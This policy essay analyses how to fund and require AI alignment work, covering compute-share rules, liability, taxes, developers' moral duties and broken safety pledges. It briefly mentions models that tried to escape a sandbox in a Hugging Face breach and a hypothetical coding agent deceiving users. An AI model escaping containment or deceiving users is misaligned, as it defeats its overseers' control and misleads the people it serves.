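Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so they burden small companies more. A $5 million audit takes 1 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.05 percent at one with $10 billion. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by Neel Guha and colleagues, therefore warns that a licensing system could concentrate the market in a handful of rich companies and impede useful safety research by everyone else. The brief finds similar difficulties with compulsory disclosure, registration and audits. It is more favorable to incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, because they would give the government information about risks without requiring a much larger staff. The state laws passed since then have largely taken this approach.

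Supporters of stricter rules reply that the rules would cover only the largest developers. This protects small companies, but the definition of "large" matters. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale could train a frontier model and still escape California's framework requirement, because its revenue would be under $500 million. ARI would instead cover any company that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company with that much to spend can't plausibly say that an audit would ruin it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly suggests that a company's annual spending on AI research or computing could trigger regulation.

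Thresholds do less to reduce the risk that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and a regulator with few experts of its own will depend on the developers' experts.

### A minimum share for safety research

A spending rule doesn't require the regulator to judge how safe a model is. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This was an appeal rather than a draft law, and it covered much more than alignment. Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in July 2026. If compute is a fair guide to the budget, the company would have had to increase that share more than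 fivefold to reach a third.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published a more detailed plan. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which they would have to publish. They could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to non-profits. This would leave 5 percent for capabilities research, a fifth of the share for safety. Because of the 70 percent floor, the safety compute would come out of capabilities research rather than service to customers, a choice that Gan models.

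The plan is mainly a way to slow AI development. The group is confident about the full version only for the point when AI can replace all of a company's programmers. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

Publication is meant to solve the problem of deciding what counts as safety research. An auditor would have trouble telling whether an experiment was about safety, but could easily check whether the company had published the code and results. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. This only partly discourages such research. If the company found a way to train models 10 percent more cheaply, publishing it would remove the advantage over rivals, but the company would still save money on its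 own training. The AI Futures Project allows for this by assuming that the 25 percent would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on them directly.

A publication requirement may also discourage researchers from running safety experiments on a company's production code, because they would have to reveal that code. If they use simpler code instead, they may learn less about the models that matter. The plan therefore allows some exceptions, which auditors would approve.

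The rule doesn't reward good research. A company that sees the 25 percent as a tax can use it up on whatever large experiment takes the least of its researchers' time. Theoretical work, which needs people more than chips, would hardly count towards the total. Donating compute to outside groups with their own ideas would help, but the companies could easily end up doing their own research just to comply.

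A fixed share of compute does make political abuse harder. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors, because this would reward safer methods as well as slowing down. But it admits that a hostile government could use those judgements to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute share is the same for every company and violations are easier to prove.

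The usual objection to any American rule this strict is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and algorithms. If that is right, a domestic rule would leave about a year for China to adopt similar rules or agree to a treaty. If China did neither, the United States could speed up again. The estimate is uncertain, and a government that expected China to catch up faster would probably give up on the rule sooner.

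### When the damage exceeds what a company is worth

Bryan and Teodoridis consider liability better suited to an uncertain technology. If the law requires a company to pay for the harm it causes, the company will look for the cheapest way to prevent that harm, so the government doesn't need to know which safeguard works.

Most American liability depends on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable precautions. This rule gives companies little incentive to do alignment research, because a court may think it reasonable to skip research that no other company does. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes applying to advanced AI the rule for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

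Even this rule fails when the damage is greater than the company can pay. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, takes an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball. Someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, but the company is worth only $800 billion. Baker assumes the company would be bankrupt after losing about half its value, so any claim above $400 billion would make no difference to it. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million, so it has 8 percent of the incentive it should have to prevent the attack.

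Baker then estimates how much the company would spend on prevention. The essay's figures imply that each $20 million spent on safety cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was. The first dollars therefore prevent far more damage than later ones, and the company stops spending when another dollar would save it less than a dollar.

| | Company can lose at most $400 billion | Company bears all $5 trillion |
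|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the company before it spends anything | $40 million | $500 million |
| Spending on safety | $13.3 million | $35.2 million |
| Expected damage to society that remains | $109 million | $8.7 million |

(Baker's figure of $122 million for the remaining risk in the first case seems to include the $13.3 million spent on prevention.) Spending the extra $22 million would prevent about $100 million of expected damage. The company has less than a twelfth of the incentive it should have, but it spends more than a third of what it should because it takes the most effective precautions first. These results depend on an invented curve. If alignment needed a large investment before it reduced the risk, a company with only $40 million at stake might spend nothing.

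The result also depends on the company's value. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market, and on the same assumptions it would spend about $19 million. Companies with the least to lose have the weakest incentive, so liability works worst for small developers, who are also the most burdened by fixed compliance costs.

Baker also considers the case where compulsory spending achieves only half as much per dollar, which could happen if staff spent much of their time writing reports for inspectors. Suppose the company spends its first $13.3 million efficiently and gets half the effect from each dollar after that. On the same curve, the best total is about $45 million, which leaves $17 million of expected damage. That is twice the damage left by efficient spending, but much less than the $109 million left by liability alone. Some wasted effort is therefore no reason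 to reject a requirement, as long as the compulsory work does not replace useful work the company was already doing. ARI would not let compliance with a federal standard protect companies from lawsuits, so that they have a reason to be careful beyond the minimum.

One way to strengthen liability is to make rival developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, expects this to give companies a good reason to share alignment methods and watch what their competitors are doing, since they could have to help pay for a competitor's disaster. Under ordinary liability, a company that shares a method saves its competitors money and gets little in return. Companies would still pay first for their own accidents, which limits the temptation to rely on the others.

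If six companies could each pay $400 billion, they would cover $2.4 trillion, or just under half of the damage in Ball's example. Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, and suggests estimating this from compute, model size and revenue. These mostly measure a company's size, so unless the formula also gave credit for good safeguards, a careful large developer would pay more than a reckless small one.

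The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead let people sue over accidents that were nearly catastrophic, as he explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). When a company causes an accident it can afford to pay for, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the much worse accident that could have happened. In Ball's example, ordinary liability leaves out $460 million of expected damage. If the same weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident, punitive damages of $46 billion for that accident would make up the difference, and the company could pay them.

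A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and a judge seems unlikely to award $46 billion on such evidence. Companies might also prevent the minor accidents without making the major one less likely. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, for example, a developer could build a stronger sandbox without finding out why its models tried to escape.

### Taxing the risk in advance

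A corrective tax charges a company for the expected harm before anything goes wrong, so bankruptcy doesn't limit the charge. In Baker's example, the government would charge $460 million at first and reduce the tax as the company became safer. The company would then spend the full $35.2 million on safety and pay only about $8 million in tax, because the risk would have almost disappeared.

But the government would need to know the risk to set the tax. If the true chance of the attack were 1 in 1,000, the tax should start at $4.6 billion. A tax on something easier to measure, such as compute, would make developers train less but would give them no reason to prefer alignment research, which also uses compute. Exempting safety research would fix that, but tax inspectors would then have to decide what counts as safety research.

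*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives other reasons to tax AI. The revenue could compensate people harmed by the technology and pay for the expert staff that regulators lack, and tax authorities already know how to audit companies. Even a badly targeted tax could support alignment indirectly if Congress spent the money on inspectors or research grants. But a tax on compute would fall most heavily on the largest developers, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move taxed activities abroad.

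### More researchers or more time

A 2024 forum post, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, asks which of the two deserves more effort. By "regulation" it mainly means slowing or pausing AI development to give researchers more time. The post assumes that twice as much time allows twice as much progress on alignment, while twice as many experts produce less than twice as much, because some ideas take time however many people work on them. Its figures imply that progress depends on the square root of the number of experts:

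progress = T × √N

Here T is the time available and N is the number of trained experts. If regulation doubles the time, the number of experts should also double, according to the post, because more people can be trained. Progress would then be 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times as great. Money alone would have to increase the number of experts eightfold to achieve the same, because √8 is also about 2.8. The post put spending on AI safety at up to $0.2 billion a year, so this would take $1.6 billion a year. Doubling the time through regulation might mean a ten-year delay, which the post estimates would cost AI companies $5 trillion.

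On these numbers, funding is far cheaper and should meet much less resistance. But the post calls the square root a very rough estimate, and if progress depends on some other power of N, the money needed to match a doubling of time and experts changes enormously.

| Power of N | Effect of doubling the experts | Funding needed to match regulation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the progress | 4 times | $0.8 billion |
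| 1/2 (the post's assumption) | 1.4 times | 8 times | $1.6 billion |
| 1/4 | 1.2 times | 32 times | $6.4 billion |
| 1/10 | 1.07 times | 2,048 times | $410 billion |

The post also assumes that twice the money produces twice as many experts. But alignment researchers take years to train, and some of a sudden increase in funding would go to higher salaries for existing researchers. If doubling the money produced only 50 percent more experts, the same progress would take about 35 times the funding, or $7 billion a year, which is still small next to $5 trillion.

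The value of extra time is also uncertain, because a year of delay now may be worth less than a year later, when researchers can study more dangerous models and use better AI to help them. The post allows for this and concedes that regulation might slow AI most near the beginning. The AI Futures Project has the same concern about its compute shares, which it expects to add time mostly at relatively low levels of capability.

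A law that requires safety research can raise funding without a long delay, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the comparison. If a law required Anthropic to use 5 percent of its compute and infrastructure spending for safety research, that would be nearly $2 billion a year at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than the post's fundraising goal for all sources combined. AI agents already do some alignment research, so a developer can use chips for some work that it would once have had to hire people to do, although compute is not a full substitute for trained experts.

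## The view that developers owe it whether or not anyone pays

Some people think AI developers already have a good enough reason to be careful, even without the added incentive of a fine or an audit. In their view, a company whose product could kill people who never agreed to the danger has to make it safe as a condition of building it at all. They also think the company shouldn't charge the public for this, just as a driver shouldn't charge pedestrians for working brakes.

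The argument has four steps:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent and without reasonable precautions.
2. Developers of powerful AI expose people to such a risk.
3. Alignment work is a reasonable precaution against it.
4. Whoever creates a risk should pay for the precautions.

The first three make alignment work a duty, but they don't settle who pays for it. Jurors, for example, have a duty to attend court, and the state pays them. The claim that the public should not have to pay for alignment therefore depends on the fourth.

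### Risk without consent

Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. If a right not to be harmed forbade every action that might cause harm, it would forbid driving. Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly passes this test, because drivers endanger one another to about the same degree and nearly everybody uses the roads or buys goods that came by road.

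It is less clear that advanced AI passes this test. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would suffer in a global catastrophe like everybody else, but does nothing that puts AI researchers in comparable danger. Developers can reply that the farmer stands to gain from new medicines and cheaper goods. That may turn out to be true, but the farmer has no way to hold them to it.

The duty to take precautions doesn't depend on settling this, because even someone with a good reason to run a risk should keep it reasonably small. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of "reasonable" in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

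B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if that accident happens. The alignment project in the running example costs the company $4 million after revenue and is worth $100 million to the public, mostly in expected harm prevented. Skipping it would be careless by a wide margin.

Followers of T. M. Scanlon would ask for more precaution, because they refuse to add up small benefits to many people and weigh the total against a grave loss to a few. They compare individuals' complaints instead, and a shareholder's complaint about a slightly lower return is weak next to that of someone who may die. The two approaches disagree about how much precaution is enough, but both require developers to take some.

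### "Somebody else would build it anyway"

Some of the best evidence that developers consider the risk serious comes from their staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, whose own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is more than 10 percent. The institute campaigns against the company's plans and chose the quotation to embarrass it. Many researchers think such estimates are far too high, and if they are right, the duty is weaker because the risk is smaller. But a company can't easily make that argument when its own head of alignment disagrees.

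Developers more often say that stopping would make no difference, because a less careful competitor would take their place. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone more zealous. Williams thought that a moral theory on which George should simply accept misses something important about him.

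People still disagree about whether George should take the job. But if he takes it because he would be more restrained than the other candidate, he has to show that restraint or he loses his excuse. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related point about AI companies in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He is confident that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, because they expect to do it more safely than their rivals, has "an even greater responsibility" to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He doesn't claim to know whether building it is moral. If this defence does justify building the technology, it also strengthens the developer's duty to do alignment work.

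### Whether alignment work is the right precaution

A developer could also reduce the risk by monitoring its models, restricting who can use them, or not building them. If alignment research has little chance of succeeding before dangerous models arrive, doing the research doesn't fulfill the duty, and the company should hold back. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, takes roughly this position. He wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. People who use the moral argument to defend alignment budgets may therefore be committed to much more than they intend.

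This view also leaves open how much alignment work is enough. By Hand's formula, a company should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Nobody can identify that point for alignment, so a company that gives safety 6 percent of its research compute can claim to have done its duty even if critics think it has barely started.

### Who should pay for prevention

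The most familiar version of the fourth step is the "polluter pays" principle, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted for environmental policy in 1972. If a factory must pay for its own filters, the price of its goods includes the cost of making them cleanly. For AI, the developer would pay for alignment and pass on what it could to customers, who at least benefit from the product.

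The economist Ronald Coase objected in 1960 to treating one side as the sole cause of a harm. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor only after the doctor built a consulting room next to it. If the two could bargain without cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement whoever held the legal right. But a farmer in Malawi has done nothing comparable to expose himself to harm from AI, and eight billion people cannot bargain with an AI company. Guido Calabresi's test from 1970 fits this case better. It puts the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which here is the developer, because only the developer can change how it trains its model.

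Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives who spend company money on social causes are spending the shareholders' money, and that shareholders could give to those causes themselves. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that this argument fails when the company can prevent a harm much more cheaply than its shareholders could repair it. The alignment project fits their point well. It costs the owners $4 million and gives the public $100 million of protection, far more than the owners could provide by donating $4 million after a release.

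Even if developers have this duty, the public may still pay. If a bankrupt firm leaves a chemical spill beside a river, the town downstream may clean it up even though it never owed the firm a cleanup. Similarly, a voter can think that developers ought to pay for alignment, expect that they won't, and support a subsidy as a precaution.

### Research that benefits everyone

The duty to take precautions most clearly covers a company's own systems. A developer that finds its coding agent deceiving users must fix or withdraw the agent. It is less obvious that the developer must also pay for a method that would mainly make its rivals' models safer, since it did not create the risks those models pose.

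A developer can't always separate making its own products safe from doing general safety research. To make its next model safe, for example, it may need to understand how deception arises in models generally. Sharing the results is a further step, but if publishing a method costs little and could prevent a disaster at another company, keeping it secret looks like letting somebody drown to keep a coat dry. That comparison is weaker if publication would give away a large commercial lead or help a reckless rival build something more capable.

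Some research costs more than any one company owes. Suppose a method that would help all six leading developers costs $60 million, a fair share is $10 million each, and three of them refuse to pay. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people's duties of beneficence don't grow when others fail to do their part. If he is right, the three willing companies owe $30 million in total, which leaves the project $30 million short. Public money could fill the gap without paying the willing companies for anything they already owed, although it would let the other three avoid paying their share.

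### Paying people to do what they owe

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a relevant example in his 1991 Tanner Lectures. It is an argument for paying a kidnapper: children should be with their parents, and the kidnapper won't return the child unless the parents pay, so they should pay. A friend could give the parents this argument in good conscience, but it is outrageous coming from the kidnapper, because the kidnapper is the one who makes it true that the child won't be returned without payment.

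An economist who tells Congress that companies will neglect alignment unless somebody pays them is in the position of the friend. A company that says this about itself is closer to the kidnapper, but only if it could afford the work and would release the dangerous model anyway. A small laboratory that says it can't do the work unpaid, because the expense would force it to close, is reporting a fact.

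Paying people to do their duty can be legitimate. Firefighters are paid to enter burning buildings, but they took on that duty by accepting the job, and they did not start the fire. The objection is strongest when the person being paid created the danger and can make more money by leaving it in place. A government that pays for neglected safety work also gives other companies a reason to neglect theirs until they are paid.

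### Blood donors and late parents

Payment might also weaken the sense of duty, an effect economists call motivational crowding out. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss made the idea famous in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many were paid. He argued that paying for blood eroded the habit of giving and attracted donors with a reason to hide infections such as hepatitis. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't show how much of this was due to payment.

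In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 262 students whether they would take the health examination needed to become a blood donor. Among the women, 52 percent agreed without payment, but only 30 percent agreed when offered about $7. When they could give the $7 to charity, 53 percent agreed. The offers had no significant effect on the men.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) tested a penalty in a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other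 four changed nothing.

Lateness rose at the centres with the fine until it was about twice its earlier level, and it stayed at the higher rate after the fine ended at the start of week 17. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher's goodwill, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. They also suggest, without appealing to morality, that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the small fine that it would be nothing worse. The ten-shekel fine was also less than the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter charged, and a much larger fine might well have worked.

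Later research found effects in both directions. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often weakened social motives and less commonly strengthened them. In studies of blood donation, Nicola Lacetera and colleagues reported in 2013 that 18 of the 19 rewards tested in the field had increased donations, but a meta-analysis by Claudia Niza and colleagues the same year found no overall effect.

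How an incentive is presented seems to matter. In 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge for plastic shopping bags, and use fell by roughly 90 percent. The amount was trivial, but shoppers understood from the charge that they should avoid taking bags, whereas parents in Haifa were given only a price.

### Companies and the people who work for them

A company that counts only money has no moral motive for a subsidy to weaken. Crowding out matters if the owners would accept some loss because they think they owe the work. Let M be the loss they would accept, in millions of dollars. With the subsidy S and the penalty F from the earlier example, the company does the project if

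S + F + M > 4.

The table leaves out penalties and assumes, where it shows crowding out, that any subsidy cuts the owners' sense of duty in half.

| Loss the owners would accept at first | Subsidy | Loss they accept afterwards | Total | Project happens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | None | $3 million | 3 | No |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million (no crowding out) | 4.5 | Yes |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 3 | No |
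| $4.5 million | None | $4.5 million | 4.5 | Yes |
| $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $2.25 million | 3.75 | No |
| $4.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.25 million | 4.75 | Yes |

The fifth row is the worrying case, because the owners would have done the project without a subsidy and a small one stops them. A subsidy above $4 million works no matter how much of the motive it destroys. If crowding out happens among AI developers, it is therefore an argument against small payments, which might include a 25 percent credit.

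Nobody has run an experiment like the one in Haifa on AI developers, and I would expect the effect on owners to be modest.

A finance department can claim a tax credit without involving anyone's conscience. The lesson that people can treat a penalty as a price applies more easily. If a company can lose at most $1 million for breaking its published safety framework, its managers may come to see that as the price of breaking it.

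Research staff are more like blood donors. Scott Stern found in 2004 that biologists accepted lower salaries from employers who let them publish, so scientists do give up money for work they value. Some AI researchers give up their jobs, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought both companies cared more about winning than about safety (Fortune, 2026). A tax credit paid to the employer gives such people more resources without changing their pay. A personal bonus for each safety paper would be riskier, because it could make work they had chosen out of concern feel like piecework.

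A temporary subsidy could affect how companies see alignment even after it ends. In the Haifa experiment, parents did not go back to their old habits when the fine ended. Similarly, by the time the ten-year credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation ran out, a company might regard alignment as something it does only when the government pays.

### What became of the promises

Developers have made several costly promises without being paid or compelled. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning systems much more capable than people, and promised that over four years the team would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune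 reported that month that the team had never received close to the promised 20 percent, which is consistent with Arbel's figure of 1 to 2 percent.

The pledge could mean a fifth of the 2023 chips in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's computing spread over all four, which is 5 percent a year. Under either reading, the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more chips. If that total doubled every year, 20 percent in the first year would become 2.5 percent in the fourth. But the team lasted less than a year, so growth explains little of the shortfall. One or two percent is less than even the 5 percent reading would require, unless OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute later.

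Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

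Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

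A company that can't put a safeguard in place can still decline to train the model, so the safeguard's impossibility is a poor reason to go ahead without it. Anthropic's case depends instead on its claim that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is George's reasoning applied to a company. It could be correct, but Anthropic benefits from believing it, so outsiders should check it. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances.

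Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their safeguards. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when caution would most hurt Anthropic's competitive position.

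Limits on military work have not lasted well either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic did keep two of its restrictions and lost its Pentagon contract as a result, so developers sometimes keep promises even when doing so is expensive.

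On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while it "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also said in their announcement that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

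The signatories include Oliver Hart, the economist who answered Friedman, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment non-profit Resolution. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They also report that the share sale raised over $81 billion, so the moral criticism evidently did not deter investors.

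The statement's charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because the company announced the February change in a public post that gave its reasons. The charge that it is racing towards something it calls dangerous is harder to answer. Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly, but Dario Amodei had defended the company's strategy a month earlier, when a critic asked why anyone should trust it. He described the strategy as a "race to the top", in which building the technology responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for others, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

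Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first one within months, and that its own policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. It describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable. The promises that developers did not keep would have been much more burdensome, because developers would have used scarce chips or lost time to competitors. A sense of duty seems to have got developers to take the less burdensome steps, which is worth having but leaves out much of what they owe if the moral argument is right.

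### Using duty and payment together

A company can have a duty and still break its promise to fulfil it, so the public shouldn't rely on duty alone. A reader of *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* commented that incentives can be used alongside efforts to make alignment a requirement or a moral obligation. That seems right, as long as the payments don't cover work the company should have done anyway.

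Whether a tax credit pays developers for work they already owe depends on its design. Suppose one developer has long spent $40 million a year on alignment, and a rival raises its budget from $5 million to $40 million. A 25 percent credit on the increase gives the rival $8.75 million and the careful company nothing. If the law instead required both to spend at least $30 million and paid the credit only on spending above that, each would receive $2.5 million. The rival would get no reward for its earlier neglect, and both would have a reason to do more than the minimum. Congress would still have to choose the minimum, and a company with unusually dangerous models might owe the public far more than $30 million of work. The credit would then pay for part of its duty.

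## Whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

A tax credit for alignment spending above a legal minimum works only if someone can tell which spending is for alignment. The same is true of a grant for safety work, or a rule that reserves a quarter of a company's compute for it. A reader of *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* asked whether the government could tell when a company was presenting capabilities work as safety work. Telling them apart can be hard even when the company is honest. Suppose researchers train a model to check each step of its reasoning before it answers. The model catches more of its own mistakes, which makes it safer to rely on, but it also gets better at mathematics, writing software and helping anyone who wants to misuse it. Experts who accept all of this could still disagree about whether the project is safety research or capabilities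 research.

### Four ways to draw the line

One way to tell safety research from capabilities research is by the researchers' purpose. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody knew how to write down. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like one. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its purpose made it safety research. By that standard, a product team that uses the same technique to make a chatbot more pleasant is doing capabilities research, even if its engineers run the same code.

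One commenter on the “clean energy” post pointed out that researchers could invent a technique for safety and then use it for capabilities, or the reverse. The commenter cited OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The commenter thought OpenAI probably used the same training method to improve the model's reasoning in general.

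An assessor also has little to judge by except the researchers' stated purpose. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that authors attach an "X-risk sheet" to their papers, explaining how the work reduces the risk of catastrophe and whether it also advances capabilities. Sceptics expected researchers to fill it in hurriedly before a deadline, like an ethics form, but a written claim gives reviewers something specific to dispute.

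Classifying research by topic is easier. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a list by a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts RLHF under teaching models human-aligned objectives. It has a separate heading for scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check). UK AISI includes scalable oversight in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. A tax inspector could apply such a list quickly. Lennart Finke used a similar method to count developers' publications, classifying them by title.

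Two projects on the same topic can have very different effects. Robustness research includes both defending a chatbot against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, and teaching a driverless car to cope with snow, which a carmaker will pay for anyway. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can also help capabilities research. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later that year, Stanford researchers tested for the same skill when designing a faster alternative to the standard architecture.

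An assessor could instead measure a project's effect. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "differential safety progress" for safety improvements that are out of proportion to other improvements. Suppose each extra point on a capability test tends to come with three extra points on an honesty test among existing models. If a new training method adds two points of capability and ten of honesty, six of the ten are what one would expect from the extra capability, so the method itself has contributed four. If it had added only six, an ordinary improvement in capability would have achieved the same result. This measure comes closest to capturing what the public wants to buy, but it needs a good test of honesty, and the results arrive only after somebody has paid for the research.

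Finally, an assessor could consider whether the company would have done the work anyway for profit. RLHF might have deserved a subsidy in 2017 and clearly doesn't now. This test protects taxpayers, but it can't define safety research, since AI companies also wouldn't pay for research unrelated to safety, such as work on medieval Latin. The test matters much less for a legal requirement than for a subsidy, because a safeguard protects the public whether or not it is profitable.

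### The ten papers in the "clean energy" post

The post lists ten papers as alignment research that also improves performance. The right-hand column below classifies each method by the improvement the post reports.

| What the method does | What improved | Kind of work, by its effect |
|---|---|---|
| A small model corrects another model's answers | Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | Mixed |
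| A small model criticises other models' answers | Quality of the criticism | Mixed |
| A model checks each step of its own reasoning | Accuracy in mathematics and common sense | Capabilities |
| Training pursues several conflicting goals at once | Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together | Mixed |
| Developers average a model's weights from before and after RLHF | Balance between alignment and the model's original abilities | Mixed |
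| Human-feedback training for answers that draw on retrieved documents | Factual accuracy | Mixed |
| A model learns to criticise wrong solutions | Mathematics | Capabilities |
| A model gets feedback on every step of its reasoning | Mathematics | Capabilities |
| Researchers adjust a model's internal activity to steer its answers | Precision of control | Mixed |
| A model generates, combines and refines its own answers | Planning | Capabilities |

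Four of the ten mainly make models better at reasoning. In the seventh, a model trained for an hour on about 50,000 examples to criticise wrong solutions matched the mathematical performance of models trained on far more data. AE Studio counts this as alignment because the training uses critical feedback instead of imitation, but by that standard almost any training with feedback would qualify. AE Studio also describes the planning method as "aligning the inference process itself", which is an even looser use of the term.

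These methods might still help with safety. Feedback on every step can make a model's reasoning easier to follow, which might help a person or program monitoring the model notice a dangerous plan sooner. But the researchers would have to measure that benefit separately.

Averaging weights is harder to classify. Its direct benefit is preserving abilities that RLHF would otherwise damage, so it looks like capabilities research on a strict reading of the effect test. But it also lowers the alignment tax, the performance a company loses by aligning its model, and so gives the company more reason to align it. An assessor who looked only at one model's scores would miss this incentive.

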